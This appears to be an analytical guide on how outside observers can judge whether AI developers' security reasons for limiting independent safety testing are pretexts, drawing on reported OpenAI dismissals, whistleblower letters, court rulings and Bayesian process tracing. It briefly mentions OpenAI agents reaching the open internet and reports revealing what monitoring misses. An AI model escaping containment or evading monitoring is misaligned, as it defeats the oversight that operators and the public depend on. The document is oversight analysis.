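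Each account gives a different reason for the dismissal. The first two rows of the table draw mainly on NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and the last column lists records that could confirm or refute each account.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer | Records that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR, and the policy in force on those dates |
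| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent | The material he sent, and his messages to managers, executives and board members |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | Her requests to IT, and the log of what she opened |

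On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three and told staff that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" but did not directly answer when asked which policies they had broken, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

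The letter's main concern about outside testing is that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope." The letter asks the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still intended to bring evaluators in.

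### What the record settles and what it leaves open

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its public reason was the handling of information. Their contact with outside evaluators was probably part of the case, because OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was included. However, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune.

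The public record doesn't show what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it or who made the decision. It also doesn't show whether colleagues had done the same things without losing their jobs.

Three people signed the letter, but no single dismissal had all three as witnesses. Korbak knows what OpenAI's head of safety told him in the meeting, while Wang and Balesni presumably know it from Korbak. The company gave Korbak that reason in private, but a private reason can be a pretext as easily as a public one. Balesni was drawing an inference when he wrote on X that the dismissals were "pretextual" and that OpenAI had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety.

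Some details count in the employees' favour. Each account mentions records or witnesses that OpenAI could use to refute it, which would be reckless if the story were invented. Wang's is the easiest to check, since a dated request to IT would support much of it. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns. Employers often avoid discussing a dismissal in the press, for privacy or on legal advice. Legal advice might also explain giving the employee no details, but privacy doesn't.

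OpenAI's account is plausible too. A researcher can share too much while meaning well, and criminals had been trying to break into METR that spring. The authors themselves write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." Korbak and an investigator could have read the policy differently, so that he sincerely believed his messages were allowed and the investigator just as sincerely concluded they weren't. In that case the company's reason would be true, but the dismissal might still be unfair.

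Their views alone don't explain the dismissals well. All three had posted in September in support of pacing or about safety concerns, but according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing, and the company didn't dismiss them all. Contact with outsiders fits Korbak and Balesni better, but it doesn't explain Wang's dismissal over an email account. Mishandled information, if it happened, would fit all three cases, but so would a wish to be rid of three prominent internal critics.

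Even if OpenAI's stated reason is true, "sensitive information" could refer to a worry about security or about competitors. The best clue is Balesni's exit call, where by his account the complaint concerned intellectual property. That would make the motive at least partly commercial.

The dismissals could also narrow outside testing without any change to a contract. Testers depend on employees to explain systems, find records and mention things the testers didn't think to ask about. If employees believe that a colleague lost his job for talking to METR, they will probably volunteer less, and a tester might not notice. OpenAI signed access agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce in November, so it did not reject outside auditors in general. Those agreements don't show how freely its staff now talk to testers, but an observer could ask the testers once their work is under way.

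### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had sent a brainstorming document on safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, after taking out anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what in it had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

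Aschenbrenner believed that the real reasons for his dismissal were different. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*, he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign, and had written a memo about what he saw as terrible cybersecurity at the company. He told Patel that he later shared the memo with board members, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it had dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

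If that is accurate, it is much better evidence of motive than anything the three reported in 2026, because it describes the company itself connecting the dismissal to the criticism. It would also mean the company had mixed motives, with the shared document as a ground for discipline and the memo as the reason the discipline was so severe. But Mowshowitz warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the conversation. He also noted that OpenAI had not responded for more than a week. In July a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, so it would have been premature to treat the silence in June as an admission.

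OpenAI may use its information rules against critics, but the two disputes are not enough to show that it does. In both, the company dismissed safety researchers over information that reached outsiders, and the researchers replied that they had removed the sensitive parts and that the company disliked their opinions. Safety researchers also exchange drafts with outsiders more than most employees do, so they would break such rules more often even if OpenAI enforced them evenly. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what happened to employees who shared similar material and had criticised nobody.

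### The "Right to Warn" letter

Aschenbrenner's interview came out on 4 June 2024, the same day as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about why such accounts are scarce. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously.

The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* summarises the signatories' complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Some staff had also agreed not to reveal that the promise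 existed. Altman acknowledged the terms and promised to fix them. The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was therefore almost worthless as evidence that they were content.

The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, has four demands:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding earned shares.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
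- Companies should let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The exception for trade secrets matters because someone who knows that a company turned away an outside tester to protect its training methods could hardly explain the refusal without touching on the secret.

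Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The criticism is fair as far as evidence goes, since readers can't test a general charge, but the signatories were complaining that they weren't free to give those details. Their letter is good evidence of the agreements they had signed, but very weak evidence of why a company made any particular decision. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." Outsiders can see those incentives too, so an insider's signature adds little.

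### Testimony in New York

In 2026 staff of other developers began to testify in public. The CBS report on the OpenAI dismissals links to a video of testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can protect a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because it is harder for a company to punish someone for answering a legal demand.

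Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He told the council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully, which a pre-training researcher would see every day. His warning that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI attracted far more attention, but it is a forecast that his job only partly qualified him to make. Neither statement explains why a developer would limit outside testing, and his work wouldn't normally have involved negotiating with testers.

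The other two witnesses show how a former employer's name can mislead. Kokotajlo testified that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet in the Hugging Face incident. He may well be right, but he had left the company two years before, so he didn't see this happen. Turner described trying to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and he said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner knows firsthand what he sent and when. The timing suggests that the review didn't decide the outcome, but it doesn't show what did.

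Current employees testified as well. OpenAI sent its head of policy development and operations, Morgan Dwyer, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Graham might know how a company decides what outsiders may test, though he was there to represent his employer. The exchange described at most length in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) was about the risk of catastrophe. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to put a number on it, and Dwyer didn't know. A question about who had last refused an outside tester, and on what grounds, would have had a factual answer.

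Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. That could encourage people who now stay silent to speak, but it would also give witnesses a financial reason to describe ordinary decisions as violations.

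### What California's law protects

The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks of AI weren't yet regulated. California's SB 53 closes part of that gap. Under it, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

- activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
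- a violation of SB 53 itself, for example of its reporting duties

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, that a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That plausibly includes Korbak and Balesni, but probably not a pre-training researcher like Coxon, or a contractor. It protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to METR, journalists or a city council aren't protected.

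SB 53 will seldom protect an employee who tells outsiders why a company cut a test short, because shortening a test to meet a launch date is not in itself a violation and usually not a specific danger. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had misdescribed the testers' role in a report the law requires and the employee reported this to the attorney general.

A lawsuit by a dismissed employee under SB 53 could reveal more about a company's motives. The employee would first have to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. A general reference to sensitive information would hardly meet that standard, so the company would have to produce the policy, records of its investigation and perhaps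 evidence of how it treated comparable cases. The three OpenAI researchers would have difficulty with the first step. They have described conversations with METR, other organisations, executives and board members, but the law would protect only those that reported a qualifying danger or violation to a recipient listed in the law.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally, send them monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. These records are dated but not public. If an employee objected through this channel before the company refused a tester, a regulator or court could later use the records to establish who knew about the objection.

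### Rules for using an insider's account

An account is best judged one sentence at a time, because the same person can be an excellent witness on one point and a poor one on the next. An employee who took part in the decision to limit a test is the best source on the motive. Someone who heard the reason from a participant is the next best. Someone who noticed only the result, such as a cancelled meeting with a tester, can give good evidence of the limit but only weak evidence of the reason. A belief about what "leadership" wanted is the weakest evidence, however senior the person who holds it. The same ranking applies to people who defend the company. OpenAI's memo would be stronger evidence if we knew that the research leader had helped decide on the dismissals.

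Documents written before the dispute are usually better evidence than later recollections. An observer who interviews a former employee should ask what exists in writing, who has a copy and what date it bears, without pressing the person to break an agreement by handing anything over. Even a calendar entry could show that the security team attended the meeting. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If it does, observers will have a written standard for judging future dismissals, though it would be unfair to apply that standard to messages Korbak sent before it existed.

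For each important claim, it helps to list who could contradict it and whether they are free to speak. METR presumably has Korbak's messages, but it declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may be bound by confidentiality, or may not want to take sides between a company it depends on for access and a researcher it worked with. OpenAI's managers may be acting on legal advice, and its current staff have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs. Their silence neither confirms Korbak's account nor casts doubt on it.

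## Test whether a stated security reason is a pretext

Once a developer publicly gives security as its reason for a limit, an observer can test that explanation directly. Courts have long done this with employers and government departments, and three US Supreme Court rulings contain most of the method. The rulings don't bind AI developers here, because most outside testing is voluntary, but their reasoning is still useful.

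### How courts examine a stated reason

Green, a Black civil rights activist, worked as a mechanic for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas until it laid him off in 1964. He accused the company of racist hiring and joined a "stall-in", in which protesters used their cars to block the roads to its plant at rush hour. The company advertised for mechanics the next year and rejected Green's application, citing the protests.

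The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) sets out three steps for claims of racial discrimination in hiring. The applicant first shows that he belongs to a racial minority and was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting him. If it does, the applicant gets a fair chance to prove that the reason is a pretext. For Green, the applicant in this case, it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts were "of comparable seriousness" to his. The Court also allowed evidence of how the company had treated Green earlier and of its general hiring record, though it warned that statistics might not settle an individual case. If Green could not show a pretext, the refusal to hire him would stand.

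An observer of AI developers can follow the same order. The observer must first show that a suitable tester asked for the access and that the developer refused, while giving similar access to others or still looking for testers. METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 would not meet this requirement, because METR doesn't report asking for more. If the developer then gives a plausible reason, the observer has to produce evidence against it.

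In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) had unusually good evidence of this kind. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that he had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking of voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". Officials first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, and only later approached the Justice Department's civil rights division. The division became interested only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then helped write the request.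 When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back for a better explanation, even though it had found in the same opinion that the Secretary's choice was reasonable on the evidence. A reason can therefore be good enough to justify a decision without having led to it. A poor reason can also be sincere, so a limit that does little for security may reflect a mistake by the company's security team rather than a pretext.

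The Court added that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had unstated ones, so mixed motives alone do not make a reason a pretext. The Secretary's voting-rights explanation failed because it was the only reason he gave and it had played an insignificant part in his decision.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented on this point. He wrote that political opponents can easily stir up accusations of pretext, and that courts would face endless disputes if they credited them on thin evidence. The majority agreed that courts should rarely review whether a stated reason is a pretext. Thomas's warning applies even more to observers of AI companies, who almost never see 12,000 pages of internal documents.

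### The accident report in the Reynolds case

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) describes how the government changed its grounds for withholding the report. It first cited a regulation on official records, but the trial judge rejected that argument. The Secretary of the Air Force then wrote that releasing the report would not be in the public interest. Finally, he filed a formal claim that the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything that wasn't classified, but the widows didn't accept. The judge ordered the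 government to let him read the report, and it refused.

The Supreme Court sided with the government without seeing the report either. It required the department head to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and it required a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. How hard a judge should press the government depended on how badly the other side needed the document. The widows' need looked weak because they had turned down the chance to question the surviving crew. Even the strongest need could not override the claim once the judge was satisfied that military secrets were at stake.

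If nobody else has tested an AI model for biological risks, an observer has good reason to look harder at the developer's refusal to allow outside testing. But the need for the test isn't evidence that the developer's explanation is false.

The daughter of one of the dead men obtained the declassified report in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it showed that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew caused the crash, and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* describes the report as containing no secrets, only evidence of negligence. On that reading, the security claim was a clear pretext.

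The families went back to court, alleging fraud, and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit judges asked whether the Air Force's sworn statements could be read as truthful. The formal claim had warned against disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". "Its" could refer to the bomber as well as the secret equipment, and the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in their original brief. In a footnote, the judges noted that the report named the electronics squadron and revealed that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. They wrote that it was nearly impossible, fifty years later, to be certain which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

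The ruling doesn't clear the Air Force, because the judges did not decide what the officials had been thinking. The families needed "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" of egregious misconduct, and their claim failed once the judges found a reasonable way to read the officials' statements as true. The report contained embarrassing facts and possibly sensitive ones, and the Air Force may have wanted to hide either or both. Even a leaked document may not show a developer's motive if it fits both explanations.

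### Six tests

These cases suggest six tests for a security explanation.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did anyone record the concern before the request, or at least before the refusal? | Voting rights came up late in the census decision |
| Stability | Has the explanation changed? | The Air Force went from a regulation to a secret mission |
| Consistency | Did the developer refuse others who posed an equal risk? | McDonnell Douglas's treatment of comparable white employees |
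| Cost | Does the developer accept the same precaution itself? | Doubts about the Justice Department's own interest in voting rights |
| Fit | Does the limit reduce the risk that the developer named? | The mismatch between the census decision and its rationale |
| Alternatives | Did the developer offer a safer way to run the test, or turn one down? | The offer of the surviving crew, and the Justice Department's refusal to discuss other data |

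### When the concern appeared and whether it changed

Suppose a tester asked OpenAI in October 2026 for internet access during a hacking test, and OpenAI refused for fear that the model would attack real websites. That reason would pass the timing test, because on 4 August, after two incidents at outside testers, OpenAI had announced a review of how it assesses such requests. The announcement wouldn't support a refusal to share training transcripts, because it doesn't mention them. The earlier record has to concern the same risk, since a general list of dangers that includes "theft" will predate almost any request.

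A genuine security concern usually leaves some record from before the refusal, such as a threat assessment or a message from the security team. If nobody raised security until a journalist called, the company may have gone looking for a rationale, as the census officials did. It is normal, though, for a concern to first appear between the request and the refusal, because security teams often don't think about a risk until they get a request that involves it. Few companies, for example, would write a policy on sharing activations before anyone had asked for them. A small team may also settle the matter in conversation and write nothing down until someone challenges the decision.

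Outsiders can more easily track changes in the explanation, because the tester has usually kept the emails. Suppose a developer refuses to share a checkpoint because it could be stolen. The tester offers to work on the developer's own machines, and the developer replies that its engineers are too busy. The tester offers to wait until after the launch, and the developer says it doesn't want to set a precedent. The developer gives a new reason each time the tester addresses the last one, which suggests that none of them was decisive. A genuine concern is more likely to become specific over time. The developer might explain that it can't log downloads from that system, and the objection should then end once the logging works.

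The change in the Air Force's explanation looks suspicious, but it too could be innocent. Lawyers have good reason to begin with the ground that reveals least, and citing a routine regulation would have protected the report without revealing that the plane was on a secret mission. Companies' explanations also change because press officers shorten them, or because two executives each mention the part they dealt with. An observer should check whether the later reason contradicts the earlier one or merely adds to it, because when motives are mixed, people can give different reasons that are all true.

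### How the developer treats others and itself

A developer might refuse to give a nonprofit a version of its model without safety training because, it says, no outsider can be trusted with one. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) can help check such a claim because it records the deepest access that OpenAI gave any of the listed outside testers of GPT-5. That access included versions with the filters off and without training to refuse harmful requests, so OpenAI couldn't truthfully say that it never lets outsiders use such a version.

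However, the record doesn't show which tester received it, so an observer can't use the record to establish that OpenAI treated two equally secure testers differently. The record also lists the longest continuous access as two to three weeks, although METR reported four weeks with GPT-5. An observer should confirm the details with the testers before relying on a comparison like this.

A developer with a genuine security concern would normally apply the same limit to everyone with the same weaknesses, including testers it likes and contractors it pays. But it can be hard to decide who is comparable. A government institute may have a secure building and staff with security clearances. A developer may have to let a cloud company hold the weights in order to run its product, a risk it needn't accept with a nonprofit. A developer could also sincerely refuse in autumn 2026 what it had allowed that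 spring, because of the incidents at testers over the summer.

One way to test a stated security reason is to compare the rule for outsiders with the developer's own practice. If a company won't let a tester read activations from a laptop but several hundred of its researchers do so from home, its concern about laptops seems to apply only to outsiders. A company that was really worried would probably restrict its own staff too, even if this slowed their research. In an extreme case, it might postpone a launch until it could give testers access safely.

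Companies do have reasons to treat employees differently, though. The company has vetted them, controls their laptops and can dismiss them. They need the access every day, and each additional person adds some risk even if hundreds already have it. Many organisations are also strict about security where this causes little inconvenience and lax where it would cause a lot. That is bad practice, and it means convenience has some influence, but the people who enforce the strict rules may sincerely believe in them.

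This test has the weakest support in the rulings. The trial judge in the census case accepted the claim that the Justice Department had shown little interest in enforcing the law it cited. Justice Thomas criticised this reasoning as a special standard for one administration, and the majority did not repeat it.

### Whether the limit works and whether something safer would

To judge fit, an observer needs to know what risks each kind of access creates. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these risks for closed models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on published research, known incidents and three workshops that RUSI, a British defence think tank, ran with testers, security specialists and staff of AI developers. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and "medium" means that the access helps but isn't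 the main route. The table gives some of their ratings.

| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access continuing after permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the weights or activations | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Change the weights or safeguards | Medium | High | Medium | High |

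The risk of theft is a convincing reason for a developer to withhold a model's weights. It is a less convincing reason to cut an ordinary question-and-answer test from four weeks to one. The claim has some basis, because distillation needs only the model's answers, and Hurel and colleagues warn that long access lets a person extract more information. But software can ask a great many questions in a week, so a cap on the number of questions would address that danger better than a cap on days. If the developer limits the days but not the number of questions, theft is a poor explanation.

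The authors call their ratings indicative. Google supported the project and developers' staff took part, so the ratings may reflect developers' fears more than a sceptic would accept. The authors still conclude that the risks don't justify a blanket restriction on outside testing.

A limit can also fail the fit test because it is only one layer of protection. A ban on downloads doesn't stop a tester from photographing the screen, but it would still hinder a thief who had only the tester's password.

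The alternatives test is often the most useful because the tester can create new evidence by proposing a safer form of access. Suppose a company refuses to send a tester the model's weights because they could be stolen, and the tester offers to work on site under supervision. If theft was the main worry, the company should be interested in the offer, or at least be able to explain which risk remains. If it refuses without explanation, theft is less likely to be the whole reason.

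Security may still be part of the reason. Supervising a visitor takes engineers' time, so the company might fear theft and also be unwilling to spend that time on the safer arrangement. Sometimes the tester declines. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods of outside testing are especially weak at preserving evaluators' privacy. A tester could reasonably refuse to load its secret test questions onto a developer's computer, and this wouldn't show bad faith on either side.

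An offered alternative is good evidence of a genuine security concern only if it lets the tester answer the same question. The Supreme Court thought the widows could get the essential facts from the surviving crew, but the accident report also blamed the mechanics and the base commander, whose mistakes the crew may not have known about. Similarly, extra days of chatting with a model are not a substitute for access to its activations.

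### A ban on publishing results

These tests are hard to apply when a developer lets a tester examine a model thoroughly but forbids the tester to publish the results, citing security.

If the developer is worried about theft of the weights, a ban on publishing results does almost nothing to prevent it. Nobody can reconstruct a model from a page of scores, and the tester already had access before the question of publishing arose. But the ban might keep dangerous methods from spreading, since a detailed report could contain prompts that defeat the model's filters, a procedure for removing its safety training or a description of what the company's monitoring misses. Hurel and colleagues list the spread of such prompts as a danger even when testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers. A report could also reveal how the company trained the model, which is mainly a commercial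 secret. The observer should therefore ask what information the company is protecting before deciding whether the ban fits the stated reason.

A developer can protect most testing methods without banning the whole report. The tester could publish its conclusion without the prompts, or wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. A reader who learns that a model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task doesn't learn how to get that help. If the developer rejects both options, protecting methods becomes a weak explanation for the ban. Some conclusions, such as "the monitoring misses requests in this language", do tell attackers what to try. But they justify a delay better than a permanent ban, because they lose most of their value to attackers once the flaw is fixed.

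A publication ban that both sides signed before the test can't be a reaction to bad results, but the company can still choose to enforce it only when the results are bad. If the company waived the ban for an earlier, favourable report with just as much technical detail, it fails the consistency test. The cost test depends on the company's own system card. If the company publishes there how often its own staff got past the filters, it can hardly claim that the tester's figure is too dangerous to publish.

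The company might reply that the tester's figure is wrong. That could be a fair objection, but it concerns accuracy, and the company shouldn't call it security. OpenAI distinguishes the two when it says it supports assessors' more detailed publications after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". If such a review drags on, an observer can ask which part is causing the delay. An answer that changes from confidentiality to accuracy after the tester has removed the confidential details would fail the stability test.

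### When the convenient reason is true

Refusing outside testing nearly always benefits the developer, for example by saving staff time or keeping a secret from competitors. This is poor evidence of a pretext, since honest and dishonest developers both benefit. McDonnell Douglas may well have welcomed an excuse to reject a job applicant who had publicly accused it of racism. But he had also helped block the roads to its plant, which was the company's stated reason for rejecting him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeals court had seriously underestimated how much weight this reason deserved.

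Security staff may have good evidence that they can't publish, such as a confidential warning from a government agency. They may also be protecting the tester. If a developer found that a nonprofit tester's network was easy to break into, citing "security" without details would be considerate, even though it would look like evasion to outsiders.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more won't provide enough scrutiny by itself. They propose that independent auditors verify developers' claims with deep, secure access. Such auditors could also examine the evidence behind a developer's refusal to allow outside testing. A developer that won't show that evidence to anyone independent, even in confidence, gives cause for suspicion. The Air Force,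 for example, refused to let the trial judge read the accident report, and the families were still arguing about its motives half a century later.

Hindsight can also make a genuine concern look false. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the government argued in the *Herring* case that documents that look trivial today may have been sensitive fifty years ago. AI secrets may become outdated much faster. A training technique that every competitor knows in 2026 might have been worth protecting in 2024. An observer should therefore judge a refusal by what the company knew when it refused. But almost any detail might help somebody, so this argument could excuse any amount of secrecy. An observer should be slow to accuse a company, but should also ask it what harm it expected and when the danger would pass.

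If critics wrongly dismiss a genuine concern, they may push a developer into giving access before it can do so safely, and the theft of model weights can't be undone. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network in 2023 after the company distributed it to approved researchers. Developers who expect critics to call every explanation a lie will also have less reason to give one. If observers wrongly accept a pretext, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed, and the company learns that it can end the discussion by citing security. When the evidence is weak, observers can avoid both errors by not drawing a conclusion about the motive.

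### Why one failed test is weak evidence

An honest developer will often fail at least one of the six tests. If it had a one-in-five chance of failing each test, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one about three times in four.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the census. It saw no particular step in the Secretary's process as improper, and it agreed that officials may arrive with a preference, ask other departments for support and have lawyers strengthen the case. It considered several points together, with the internal documents in front of it, before finding the explanation contrived.

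Failures can also share a cause, and then three are not much stronger evidence of a pretext than one. A company that keeps poor records may have no early note of its concern, give testers different explanations and forget what it allowed someone else last year. It would then fail on timing, stability and consistency only because it is disorganised.

Several signs of a pretext are more persuasive together when no single innocent explanation covers them all. Suppose a developer refuses a tester on security grounds, but its security team has no record of the request. The developer then turns down supervised work in its own office, and in the same month it gives the same access to a business partner with weaker security. Bad record-keeping might explain the missing record, and a shortage of engineers might explain the refusal of supervised work. Neither easily explains the partner's access, because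 the developer had the staff to set it up and accepted a greater risk of theft than the one it cited. The partner might have had a much stronger need for the access, so an observer should check that before calling the security reason a pretext.

Passing a test is also limited evidence. A company can pass the timing test every time by writing a broad security policy years in advance, then citing it whenever it wants to refuse outside testing for other reasons.

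Observers often can't apply all six tests, and a developer hasn't failed a test that nobody could apply. Observers can usually judge fit from public information, once they know exactly what the developer refused. To judge stability and alternatives they need the tester's correspondence, and to judge consistency they need to know what other testers received. Timing is usually the hardest to establish, because a press statement seldom shows whether the internal concern came before the decision, and the relevant documents belong to the company.

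## Combine the evidence and word the finding

Caveats, press reports and insiders' accounts usually give an observer several clues to the motive, but none that settles it. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to explain a single war or reform, and some use a method called process tracing. They list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for that evidence.

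### Four kinds of test

Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, grades a clue by two questions. Would the explanation have been certain to produce it? Could anything else have produced it? The answers give four kinds of test:

- An explanation that fails a hoop test is dead, but passing helps it very little. A murder suspect who was out of town is innocent, while one who was in town may or may not be guilty. If a developer had no launch planned when it cut a test short, the launch schedule can't be the reason.
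- Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does little harm. An example would be an email, sent before the refusal, in which the head of product turns a tester down because of the launch date. Outsiders hardly ever see such emails, so not having one proves little.
- A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way, like a bank camera that films the robbers' faces. Complete and honest minutes of the meeting that set the limit would come close.
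- A straw in the wind slightly favours one explanation. A ten-day test just before a launch is a straw in favour of schedule pressure.

Van Evera admits that researchers mostly have to work with "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, which can favor an explanation but can't confirm it or rule it out. The same is true of evidence about why developers limit access, so the practical problem is how to combine several weak pieces of evidence.

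Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, treats the four tests as points on a continuous scale. The scale is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds between the two explanations:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Evidence can fit an explanation and still make it less likely, because it fits a rival explanation better. For example, a company worried about security might well insist on reading a tester's report before publication, but a company worried about its image would almost certainly insist on it, so the demand counts slightly against security as the motive.

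How strongly a piece of evidence supports an explanation also depends on the rival explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Fairfield argued that the opposition accepted it because the president had publicly challenged them over inequality during an election campaign. Officials said the government had considered ending the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than if Chile's consensual institutions had produced the reform, but only about twice as probable as if the right's supporters had come to own less of what the subsidy covered.

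The two authors measure such ratios in decibels, as engineers do with sound. Each factor of ten adds 10 decibels. They treat about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, as decisive. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences smaller than about one decibel.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a company refuses to let a nonprofit tester examine the activations of its new model. Assume for now that exactly one of three motives led to the refusal: security, commercial interest or the launch schedule. An observer who thinks activations are risky to share might start with probabilities of 0.4 for security and 0.3 for each of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented.

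The company gives no reason for the limit. Suppose the chance of this is 0.85 if the motive is security, 0.95 if it is commercial and 0.90 if it is the schedule. Security is the most respectable of the three motives, so a company is a little more likely to state it. But companies rarely give a reason whatever the motive, and METR's recent reports include a developer's reason for only one of eight limits.

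To update the probabilities, multiply each starting probability by the chance of silence under that motive:

- Security: 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34
- Commercial: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285
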